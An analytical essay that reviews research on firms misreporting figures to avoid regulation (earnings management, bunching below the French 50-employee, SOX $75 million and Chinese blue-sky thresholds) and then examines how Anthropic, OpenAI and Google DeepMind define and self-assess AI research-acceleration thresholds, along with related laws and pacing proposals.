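Outsourcing was a major issue in the 2004 US elections. In *Elections and Discretionary Accruals*, Ramanna and Roychowdhury (2010) studied outsourcing firms with links to congressional candidates. The connected firms that outsourced more had more income-decreasing accruals, mostly in the two calendar quarters just before the vote. A slow change in the firms' business would not explain that timing. The firms were partly protecting the candidates. In *Accounting Information as Political Currency*, published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Ramanna describes a low reported profit as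 a possible in-kind campaign contribution, since a candidate may suffer if a friendly company is seen to prosper by sending jobs abroad.

Baloria and Klassen, in *Supporting Tax Policy Change Through Accounting Discretion*, found a similar pattern in reported tax rates before the 2012 election. Firms that gave money to candidates who favoured a lower corporate tax rate reported higher tax rates in the two quarters before the vote, compared both with neighbouring quarters and with firms that backed other candidates. A company can argue for a tax cut more easily if it appears to be paying a lot of tax.

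Jung's *Powerful Politicians, Political Costs, and Income Smoothing* (2015) has one of the better designs for establishing a cause. When a senator becomes chair of an influential committee, firms in the senator's home state may expect favours, but also more attention from journalists and rivals. These appointments happen in different states in different years, for reasons largely unrelated to any firm's accounts. Jung compared how home-state firms and other firms changed over the same period. The home-state firms smoothed their earnings, holding down large profits that might have attracted criticism, and did so less once the senator had left the post. Smoothing differs slightly from understating, since it also raises reported profit in bad years.

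### Firms that did the opposite

Reporting low profits does not always help a firm with its regulator. Bank regulators worry most about banks failing, and Moyer found in 1990 that commercial banks' accounting choices did not fit the political cost hypothesis. American states often set electricity prices so that utilities earned a fair return on their assets. This gave utilities a reason to make their assets look large, and Jarrell found in 1979 that they inflated the reported values. Managers in both industries may still have been responding to the regulator, but a researcher who expected every regulated firm to look poor would have counted these results against the hypothesis.

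Rosencrants (1999), in *Conflicting Incentives for Earnings Management in Regulated Companies*, found opposite behaviour within the US airline industry. Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes in the United States, and set minimum and maximum fares. It collected accounts from every airline and restricted competition when profits fell, which helped the established airlines and held back the charter companies. In 1970, when fuel was short and inflation was high, the established airlines' discretionary accruals were significantly more negative than the charters', and more negative than in the surrounding years.

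Around 1980 fuel prices and inflation were rising again, but by then Congress had deregulated the industry. Rosencrants found no significant understatement of profits in either group. This is unusually good evidence for a political motive, because the low accruals did not return with the economic trouble.

The charter airlines are harder to explain. Rosencrants expected their discretionary accruals to show no unusual change in 1970, but they were higher than in the surrounding years. Perhaps companies that wanted permission to grow also wanted to look financially sound, but that explanation was offered only after the result was known.

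Some findings don't fit the political cost hypothesis. When oil prices rose during the Arab Spring, the unusually low accruals came mainly from relatively small oil and gas producers, which had less to fear from politicians than large ones. They may just have been saving some of a good year's profit for a worse one. That possibility also somewhat weakens the evidence from the Gulf crisis, since oil companies have the same reason to smooth their profits whenever prices jump.

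### How reliable are the estimates?

Almost all of these results depend on estimates of normal accruals. In *Detecting Earnings Management* (1995), Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney tested five models for estimating them, including Jones's. The models gave false alarms no more often than expected for randomly chosen firms, but all five gave too many for firms with extreme financial performance. Firms under political scrutiny, such as steelmakers losing money to imports or oil companies profiting from a war, often perform extremely well or badly, so these studies are especially prone to false alarms.

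A common remedy is to match each firm with another in the same industry that is performing about as well, and subtract the second firm's discretionary accruals from the first's. This works less well when the regulator investigates the whole industry, because the matched firm may be understating its profits too.

Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney also found that tests based on these models had little power to detect manipulation of 1% to 5% of assets, which is about as much as one could expect from most managers. In Galligan's cable sample, for example, discretionary accruals varied from firm to firm with a standard deviation of about 3% of assets. With 24 firms, the standard error of the average is 3 / √24, or about 0.6%. If the firms had understated their profits by an average of 1% of assets, a test at the usual 5% level would have detected it only about half the time. A 1% understatement by a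 single firm would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

Failing to find shading is therefore weak evidence that none took place. Low statistical power also makes the positive findings less trustworthy. In a sample like Galligan's, an estimated average has to reach about 1% of assets to be statistically significant. If the true average were 0.5%, only samples that happened to exaggerate it would give a significant result.

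Journals make this worse by favoring significant results over null ones. Researchers also have many choices. *Discretionary-Accruals Models and Audit Qualifications* (2000) lists six popular models, and within each a researcher must still decide which years count as the investigation and whether to include deferred taxes. Galligan's full-sample result depended on that last choice. A few of the published findings are probably accidents of this kind, and the average effect in the literature is probably too large. Dissertations are somewhat less exposed to publication bias, since doctoral students must write up their results whatever they are, and both Galligan and Rosencrants reported some that went against their predictions.

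Accounting researchers still disagree about how strong this kind of evidence is. Godsell and colleagues concluded from the European trade cases that modern methods can detect firms understating their profits where the incentives are clear. That seems right for the better-designed studies. Chance might produce one low average, but it is less likely to explain why cable-only firms understated profits when diversified ones did not, or why established airlines did so under regulation and stopped after it ended.

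Some researchers have avoided estimating accruals. Wong (1988) studied a tax credit that New Zealand gave to exporters. Accounting rules let firms report the credit as either extra sales revenue or a lower tax bill, and the final profit was the same. The credits were politically sensitive, and firms with low reported tax rates tended to report them as revenue, which kept those rates from looking even lower. Wilson and Shailer (2007) studied one company, Tooth & Co, and found that it understated its earnings in periods of high political costs and regulatory pressure. One company's history can't establish how common the practice is. But there are only a handful of leading AI developers, and a close study like this is likely to be more useful than a regression for questions about a single one of them.

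### Did the lower profits change any decision?

None of these studies shows that a regulator decided differently because a firm had understated its profits. Several show that officials used accounting figures. Members of Congress argued about cable companies' profits, and the Civil Aeronautics Board required monthly accounts to spot airlines in difficulty. Makar, Alam and Pearson, in *Antitrust Merger Investigations And The Quality Of Reported Earnings*, concluded that firms in merger cases between 1974 and 1992 managed their earnings to influence the authorities, which is a finding about the firms' intent.

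To show that understating profits worked, a researcher would need to compare outcomes in similar cases where firms understated them by different amounts. This is difficult because the firms that understate most may also have the weakest or the strongest cases. The Civil Aeronautics Board did protect the established airlines after 1970, but the industry had record losses by then, and the Board might well have done the same if every airline had reported honestly. In cable, understating profits did not prevent regulation, and Congress passed the new law over President Bush's veto in October 1992.

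Magnan and colleagues found signs in the stock market that investors weren't misled by the Canadian firms' low reported earnings. Officials can also learn to discount figures that suit the firm reporting them, and Bleibtreu and colleagues modeled mathematically what happens when they do.

In the model, a firm privately learns how well it is doing and must publicly report either "good" or "bad". An accounting standard sets the line between the two, but the firm can break the standard at some risk. Officials then revise a policy that is gentler on firms in bad condition, while investors pay more for firms in good condition. The more a firm stands to gain from the policy, the more reason it has to report "bad" falsely. The officials know this, so when a firm has more to gain, they put less weight on a "bad" report and change the policy less.

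In the model, a politically connected firm reports "good" to investors more often than an unconnected one, because a friendly politician can stop officials from tightening the policy after a good report. Ramanna and Roychowdhury found that connected firms lowered their reported profits in 2004, but those firms were protecting a politician, a motive the model leaves out.

The model assumes that officials understand the firm's incentives and adjust for them correctly. Real officials may need some experience before they can do this. By 1994, two years after Congress passed the cable law, staff at the Federal Communications Commission were reportedly planning to monitor depreciation closely whenever a cable company used its costs to justify a higher price.

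## Do self-reported figures collect just below regulatory thresholds?

The studies of firms under investigation have to estimate what each firm's profits would otherwise have been. When a rule takes effect at a fixed number, researchers can avoid much of that difficulty by counting the firms that report figures on each side of it. If a costly law starts at 50 employees and far more firms report 49 than 50, the law is probably the reason. Economists call this clustering *bunching*.

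Researchers have found figures clustered just below regulatory thresholds in French headcounts, American share values and Chinese air pollution readings. In France and China, misreporting seems to explain much of the clustering. American companies near their threshold also changed how they invested and paid shareholders.

### How economists measure bunching

Economists first used bunching to study taxes and later applied it to regulation. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016), a review of the method, distinguishes two kinds of rule that cause it. A *kink* is a change in slope, such as a higher tax rate on each euro earned above some level. A *notch* is a jump, such as a set of duties that applies in full once a firm has fifty employees. A firm can save a lot by stopping at 49, so we expect unusually many firms just below the threshold and unusually few just above it.

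To measure bunching just below a threshold, researchers estimate how many firms would have reported figures in that range without the rule. They sort the reported figures into narrow bins and fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins near the threshold. They then extend the curve across the gap and compare it with the observed counts there.

Suppose that 100 firms in some country report 40 employees, 98 report 41, and the number keeps falling by two with each extra employee. The same line fits the firms that report 53 or more. Near a threshold of 50, the counts look like this:

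| Employees reported | 48 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms expected from the line | 84 | 82 | 80 | 78 | 76 |
| Firms observed | 94 | 122 | 50 | 64 | 70 |
| Difference | +10 | +40 | −30 | −14 | −6 |

There are 50 more firms than expected below the threshold and 50 fewer above it, which is the pattern we would see if 50 firms had moved below it to avoid the rule.

The method assumes that the counts would have been smooth without the rule. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017) showed in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* that if the underlying distribution could have any shape, one cannot infer how strongly people respond to a tax from the amount of bunching at its threshold.

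The counts also can't show how the 50 firms ended up below the threshold. Each may have turned away an applicant, which is a *real response* because the firm is actually smaller. Or it may have hired the applicant and left them off the form, which is a *reporting response*. The best way to tell which happened is to find a second measure of the same thing that the firm doesn't control.

### French firms with 49 employees

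A French firm that reached 50 employees had to organise elections for a works council, set up a health and safety committee and share some of its profits with its staff. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied the population of French firms from 1995 to 2007 using a model in which some firms stay small to avoid these rules. They estimated that the rules cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour.

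Their headcounts came mainly from tax returns, which employers fill in themselves. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (*Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, 2022) rebuilt the headcounts for 2002 to 2015 from social security records, which list every employee individually. The large peak at 49 employees in the tax returns disappeared in the social security records.

Even at sizes well away from the threshold, where employers had nothing to gain, about half of firms declared fewer employees than the records showed. Close to the 50-employee threshold, the share rose to about 70%. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out exactly one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, so declared headcounts of 49 were more common than careless mistakes would produce. The pattern was still visible among firms more than 20 employees over the threshold.

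Firms with 48 employees in the records were not unusually likely to declare 49, as they should have been if the declarations were right and the rebuilt headcounts were wrong.

French labour law counted full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers made one employee, but in practice the rules followed the headcount that firms declared. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount reached 50, but did not jump when the full-time equivalent did. Askenazy and colleagues think this is because the declared figure was the only one that unions and employees could easily see. Labour inspectors could demand the full records, but the researchers read thousands of pages of inspectors' reports and found no sign that the inspectors checked firms' sizes. The tax authorities had little reason to check either, because the declared headcount generally didn't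 affect the tax bill.

An employer could save a lot of money at very little risk by declaring just under 50 employees. Firms that declared just over 50 made about €1,100 less profit per employee each year than those that declared just under, a difference of roughly €55,000 per firm. The works council and profit sharing accounted for most of the difference.

The rules may still have had a small effect on actual employment. Firms that declared 49 employees grew as fast on average as those that declared more, but the true size of firms just below the threshold changed slightly less from year to year. Askenazy and colleagues also don't claim that the rules cost employers nothing, and an employer who hides workers to avoid a rule presumably finds that rule costly. But their evidence undermines estimates of that cost that assume every firm declaring 49 employees had stopped growing.

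### American companies below $75 million

The United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Section 404 of the act requires managers to assess their company's controls over financial reporting, and an outside auditor to check the assessment. An industry association estimated that complying could cost small companies nearly 3% of revenue. The Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly postponed the requirement for companies with a *public float* below $75 million. Public float is the market value of the shares not held by directors, managers or very large shareholders.

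French employers could write down a smaller number, but American companies can't do that with their share price, because investors set it. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) looked for what companies did instead. (Zimmerman also helped found positive accounting theory.) The sample had 6,946 observations, each covering one company in one year, from before and after the Act. The paper compared exempt companies with other small companies that had already crossed the threshold. The second group had little reason to manage their float, because under the original rules they could regain the exemption only by shrinking below $25 million.

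After the Act, the exempt companies became 8.5 percentage points more likely to stay under $75 million the following year, relative to the comparison group. Some of this came from real changes in what the companies did. Exempt companies with a float of at least $45 million cut their investment by 3.3% of total assets compared with smaller exempt companies. They were also more likely to pay out cash to shareholders, and they reduced the number of shares in outsiders' hands by about 4%.

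The Commission looked at a company's float on only one day a year, the last business day of its second fiscal quarter. Gao and colleagues found that exempt companies released more bad news in that quarter, although this result rests on only 175 observations. Exempt companies were also 5.4 percentage points less likely to report higher earnings than a year before. That difference was only marginally significant, but their earnings then rose unusually fast in the third quarter. We would expect this reversal if managers had held earnings down, and Jones did not find it in the import cases. *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* (Nondorf, Singer and You, 2012) also found that companies near the line temporarily lowered their market value in the second quarter, and that companies with powerful chief executives were more likely to do so.

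Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, found that complying with the Act reduced the market value of small firms, which gave them a reason to avoid it. Iliev wanted to compare companies with a float just above and just below $75 million in 2004, but noticed some bunching below the line in a sample of 301. The comparison would be biased if companies had chosen which side to be on, so Iliev used their float in 2002, before they had any reason to manage it.

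*Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* (Dharmapala, 2023) later applied the method described above to public float data from far more companies. From 2003 to 2015, the fitted curve predicted 1,121 observations between $66 million and $75 million, but there were 1,272. The excess of 151 is about 12% of the observed number. There was no bunching before the Act, so the threshold is the likely cause.

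The effect is modest, however, and it almost vanished after 2009 even though the threshold remained. Complying may have become cheaper after regulators relaxed the auditing standard in 2007. But Dharmapala points out that bunching may be weak either because the rule costs companies little or because they find it expensive to stay below the threshold.

The float depends partly on the company's own judgement about which shares belong to insiders. Dharmapala describes a 2016 study of 716 companies in which Gao found that those facing higher compliance costs classified more of their shares as insider-held. This lowers the reported float without anyone buying or selling a share.

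### Chinese cities and blue-sky days

From 2000, China's major cities had to publish a daily air pollution index, which they based on their own measurements. A day with an index of 100 or less was officially a "blue-sky day", and the central government judged local officials by the number of these days. According to *Gaming in Air Pollution Data* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2013), a city needed 80% blue-sky days to qualify for a national environmental award from 2003, and 85% from 2007.

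According to Time's *More Sketchy Pollution Numbers*, Chengdu's reported pollution figures for 2007 were just under the limit on 52 days and just over it on none.

Officials can also produce blue-sky days honestly, by closing factories or restricting traffic when they are short of their target. Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, found a way to distinguish these actions from false reporting. Closing factories lowers pollution, but nobody can control the exact level, because wind and thousands of separate sources also affect it. Real reductions should therefore produce a cluster of days somewhere below the limit, with the number of days falling smoothly as pollution readings cross the limit. A sudden drop exactly at the limit suggests that someone changed the figures.

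Ghanem and Zhang obtained confidential daily readings for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. For coarse particles, the pollutant responsible for most bad days, 61 cities had a significant drop at the limit and 50 did not. Chance alone would produce about five or six such drops. The researchers also tested two arbitrary limits where officials had nothing to gain, and found almost no drops.

Officials may have been able to understate pollution without inventing any numbers, because a city needed only 12 hours of valid readings to calculate a day's average for particles. It could discard the hours with the highest readings and blame faulty equipment.

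Ghanem and Zhang also compared 13 pairs of neighbouring cities on days with similar weather, using visibility readings from weather stations, whose staff had no stake in the pollution figures. In nine pairs, the two cities' reported pollution differed suspiciously. These differences appeared mostly on clear days with little wind, when residents would have had trouble noticing a false report. This evidence is weaker, because neighbouring cities' pollution can differ even when both report it accurately.

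The method would not detect a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading, because the whole distribution would shift and there would be no drop at the limit. The 50 cities that passed may therefore still have misreported. Even in cities that failed, misreporting could account for only a small share of the good days. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020), in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution Data*, estimated that Beijing had manipulated between 4% and 16.8% of its reported blue-sky days each year.

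### When misreporting is the easier response

Misreporting was most common where the people who faced the consequences also produced the figure. French employers counted their own staff, and Chinese cities ran their own monitors. Investors set the price that American companies had to use, and the evidence of real changes in behaviour is much stronger there. Three cases can't establish a general rule, but the pattern is plausible because changing a number on a form is easier than cancelling an investment.

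It also mattered whether anyone compared the figure with another source. The French state already held the social security records that exposed the false headcounts, but its inspectors did not use them to check the headcounts. China's central government relied on the cities' own reports until it announced an automatic monitoring system in 2012. The system sends readings directly from the equipment to the government and the public, and *E vs G Environmental Policy and Earnings Manipulation in China* describes it as much harder to manipulate.

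All three rules had a sharp threshold, which explains where the reports collected but doesn't explain why some organisations misreported and others changed their behaviour. A Chinese day with an index of 101 counted as no better than one with an index of 300, so officials could gain a blue-sky day with the smallest change by altering a reading just above 100. If the penalty had risen gradually, they would have had a reason to shade every reading a little, and researchers looking for bunching would have found nothing.

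These methods need a lot of data. Dharmapala had 160,988 observations of public float, about 10,000 of them in the relevant range and period, and still called the dataset small for the purpose. Only a few companies report on AI research acceleration. Suppose ten developers each published four figures a year, and five of the forty fell just below a threshold. An excess proportionally as large as the one Dharmapala found would amount to less than one report. An honest developer whose research is steadily speeding up will also pass through 1.9 on its way to 2.

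A second measure can be useful even for a single firm. One French company paid its staff no share of its 2005 profits, saying it had fewer than 50 employees. Its works council later hired an auditor, who calculated that the company had employed 50.31 people in November 2004. The company's own auditor calculated 49.98. The two auditors disagreed by similarly small amounts about two other months. Workers went to court in 2009, and France's highest civil court accepted the works council's figures in June 2017.

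## What happens when an AI developer reports that a research threshold is crossed?

French law fixed both the fifty-employee threshold and the duties that came with it, so employers could look up what hiring a fiftieth employee would require of them. AI developers write most of their own thresholds for research acceleration, judge whether they have crossed them, and can rewrite them later. California, New York and the European Union all regulate advanced AI without setting any limit on acceleration. The risk to a developer of reporting a high figure therefore depends mainly on its own promises and on laws it expects legislators to pass.

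### Anthropic's current test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, gives two ways the company can cross its threshold for automated AI research. The first is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five.

The second is the doubling of progress. Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in the overall capabilities of AI, compared with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and "the fastest rate of extended progress" it observed without such help, over at least three generations of models. Anthropic must also find it plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to AI doing research or engineering work, and not to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.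 Finally, it must seem likely that progress would accelerate even more if the trend continued.

The attribution condition is fairly easy to meet, because the attribution only has to be plausible. But the policy doesn't specify how much of a speed-up AI must have caused, so two analysts who agreed that AI had caused a third of it could still disagree about whether the condition was met.

The words "or expect" mean that a forecast is enough for Anthropic to meet the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that this is useful because benchmark results show faster progress only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that waited for them would act late. Anthropic relied on this wording on November 10, when it told investors that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check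 than a past trend, and Anthropic did not say which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them.

### How the threshold changed

Anthropic first added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and has redefined it several times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split the threshold in two to clarify which abilities called for stronger safeguards. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It reached the higher level if it could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in the rate of effective scaling, which is roughly the combined growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic could rule out both levels by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

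Under that version, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, or act as though the model had crossed it. This became harder to show as the models improved. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but said that this was increasingly difficult to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which covered much of what the threshold would have required.

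Two weeks later the company replaced the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) had no entry-level threshold, though a separate category covered sabotage by AI systems. Anthropic would now treat the research threshold as crossed once it judged a model able to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one. It justified the rewrite mainly as a response to a collective action problem, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It had also found that fixing a list of controls in advance for future models was too rigid.

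Readers then pointed out that the new wording could mean either twice the progress or twice the researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified progress. It also changed the baseline from 2018–2024 to the pace expected without AI. It added the attribution condition and the alternative of meeting the threshold by replacing all research staff. Anthropic called the update minor on its website but acknowledged in the policy's changelog that it had made "some substantive changes" to match the original intent.

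The choice between the two readings mattered a great deal. In March, Anthropic's research staff had estimated that AI increased their productivity by a median factor of about 4. Even if the true figure was well below that, the company had probably already crossed a threshold of doubled productivity. The reading it chose is much harder to satisfy, but is also more natural for a phrase about compressing two years of progress into one.

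Version 3.4 raised the threshold again. The threshold was supposed to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic decided that it shouldn't count as crossed if overall progress were constant or slowing, even if progress were still dramatically faster than it would be without AI. Whatever was slowing progress could keep offsetting the help from AI and prevent the trend from ever accelerating. The company therefore added the second baseline. It also required further acceleration to be likely, where Version 3.1 had required only that it could happen.

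Two hypothetical companies illustrate the effect. Suppose AI progress averaged a pace of 1 from 2018 to 2024, its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to it was 1.2, and the other conditions are met.

| | Pace without AI today | Actual pace | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 0.6 | 1.4 | Not crossed (1.4 times) | Crossed (2.3 times) | Not crossed (1.2 times) |
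| Company B | 1.1 | 2.3 | Crossed (2.3 times) | Crossed (2.1 times) | Not crossed (1.9 times) |

At Company A, the case Anthropic described, ordinary progress has slowed and AI is making up the difference, so it seems reasonable to say that there is no runaway acceleration. Company B is a harder case because its research has clearly sped up, and it fails the July test for acceleration only because its best earlier period was better than average. Any company that passes the July test also passes the April test, but a company can pass the April test without passing the July one.

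The timing could look suspicious. The change took effect on July 8, and the first assessment under the new test, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), covered models as of July 15. The same two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, propose changes to the policy and determine whether the company has crossed the threshold, although the board must approve the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

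Changing a threshold is different from understating a figure, though. It resembles the corporate lobbying over accounting rules that Watts and Zimmerman studied in 1978. Anthropic announced each change and gave a reason that makes sense on its own. Outsiders could in principle apply the April test to the July models, but they would need Anthropic's estimate of how fast the company would have progressed without AI.

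### What crossing costs Anthropic

Once Anthropic crosses the threshold, its policy calls for ambitious research into protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers. The company also plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It will examine its models systematically for dangerous tendencies. Its own testers must become better at bypassing its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes combined. It must then publish its progress on these measures in its risk reports, subject to outside review.

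Anthropic had started much of this work before it reported any crossing. It had launched the security research projects by April 2026, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed its internal testing goal on October 6, at least for safeguards against biological weapons. Reporting a crossing therefore adds less work than the list suggests, because the company would have done some of it anyway.

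The outside review of a heavily redacted report is more clearly an extra burden. Anthropic must send the full version to a reviewer within a week of sending it to its board, withholding only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and is asked to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the redactions were justified. A critical review could embarrass the company, but the reviewer can't order it to do anything.

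The most serious possible consequence is a delay in development, which depends on what competitors are doing. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it promises to delay as needed until it matches their safety.

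Neither situation is likely to arise soon. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Amodei's view that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes a clear lead unusual. Strong evidence about the safety of every competitor would be at least as hard to get. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it hasn't promised to. The policy contains tougher recommendations for the whole industry, including security that can withstand the strongest state-backed attackers who are not bound by similar rules. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

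Crossing a research threshold would have had much more serious consequences under the 2025 policy. Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and the higher research threshold required, at minimum, security against state-level attackers. A company without that security would have had to stop. The 2026 rewrite removed this unconditional barrier, which critics can fairly call a weakening of the policy. It also gave Anthropic less to gain from reporting a low figure. When the company reported a crossing in November, it added only that it was "evaluating the implications".

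### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The "Critical" level requires fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it either by an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or by generational advances, such as the one from o1 to o3, happening five times as fast as in 2024 for several months.

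At the High level, OpenAI must have stronger security controls. At the Critical level, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, which on paper is a much more severe consequence than anything in Anthropic's current policy. But the Critical level comes much later, so a developer with an acceleration of 3 could be well past Anthropic's threshold and far short of OpenAI's threshold for halting. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the models and makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI publishes its findings with major releases. It has reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

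Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) sets separate levels for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reaches the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. The framework recommends security measures for both levels, with stronger ones for automation. DeepMind also reviews the safety case before using such models internally on a large scale. Its own governance bodies make these decisions, and it aims to inform government authorities if a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety.

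Each of the three companies judges for itself whether it has crossed its threshold, and the same research could cross one company's threshold but not another's. Comparing their announcements would therefore reveal little about which company's research has accelerated most.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risk from the company's internal use of its models, which is where research acceleration happens. These companies must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of this risk.

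Acceleration by itself falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of a few specific dangers, such as help with making biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control. A doubling of research speed could make such incidents more likely, but SB 53 does not separately require a developer to report the doubling.

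The law requires companies to follow their published frameworks, which could make voluntary thresholds binding. Anthropic's policy largely avoids this because, according to a footnote, Anthropic addresses the definitions in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Whether the state could enforce the doubling test would therefore depend on how Anthropic treats it in those documents.

SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. If a developer's best estimate of its acceleration is 2.1 and it publishes 1.8, the attorney general would have to show that the figure was material to catastrophic risk and that no one could reasonably have arrived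 at it in good faith. That would be hard to prove when the estimate is uncertain. The penalty is also tiny for a company like Anthropic, whose November share offering valued it at $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

New York's RAISE Act, like California's SB 53, has no threshold for AI research acceleration. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, including in how it treats frameworks and false statements. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315.

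The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each model that poses a systemic risk. The code addresses research acceleration more directly than the American laws do, since it lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider when looking for risks. But it sets no limit on acceleration. Developers must assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but the main report is due when they put the model on the European market. Most of these duties may therefore not apply to a model used only inside an American company.

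The penalties in Europe are much larger. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers for breaking the rules or for giving incorrect or misleading answers to its formal requests for information. The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Securities law may be the strongest legal protection against a false figure. A company that sells shares in the United States is liable to investors for materially false or misleading statements in its registration documents, generally even if it didn't intend to deceive them. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its offering, so its potential liability was far greater than any fine under SB 53. Because the law protects investors, it gives a company a reason to be accurate about acceleration when the figure affects the value of its shares. But it doesn't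 require a slowdown, and it applies differently to developers that have never sold shares to the public.

### Proposals that would raise the cost

Legislators could attach much heavier consequences to acceleration, and Dario Amodei has asked them to. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he called for mandatory testing of AI models for several dangers, including automated research. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Limits on the rate of progress would need agreement among companies and, for some measures, help from government.

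On November 30, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining five elements of a possible law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and rules for pacing the frontier. The speed limit would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Government could also block the release, training or internal use of models that posed an unacceptable risk.

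Anthropic adopted a shorter version immediately. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The company calls this commitment an experiment. Häggström (2026), who quotes it in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it hopelessly inadequate. Häggström assumes six further generations of Claude for the sake of argument, over which the waits would total 84 days. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

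*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) used a model of AI progress to estimate how long these measures would delay two milestones. The table gives the median delays, assuming that developers kept up each waiting period as AI took over more of the research.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
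|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The later milestone moves further because the waits add up from one generation to the next. The six-week training delay would gain only two or three days by this estimate, since the company's research continues in the meantime, though Lifland suspects the model slightly understates the effect. All these figures are very uncertain. The longer waiting period might also prove less effective than estimated, because Lifland assumed it would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in an AI model.

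A wait of two or three months is a serious commercial disadvantage when the leading developers are only a few months apart. But if the law applied to every developer near the frontier, none of them would lose its place to another American company. Amodei can therefore consistently support a legal wait of 60 to 90 days while adopting only 14 days alone, although the gap shows how much competition limits what the company will do voluntarily.

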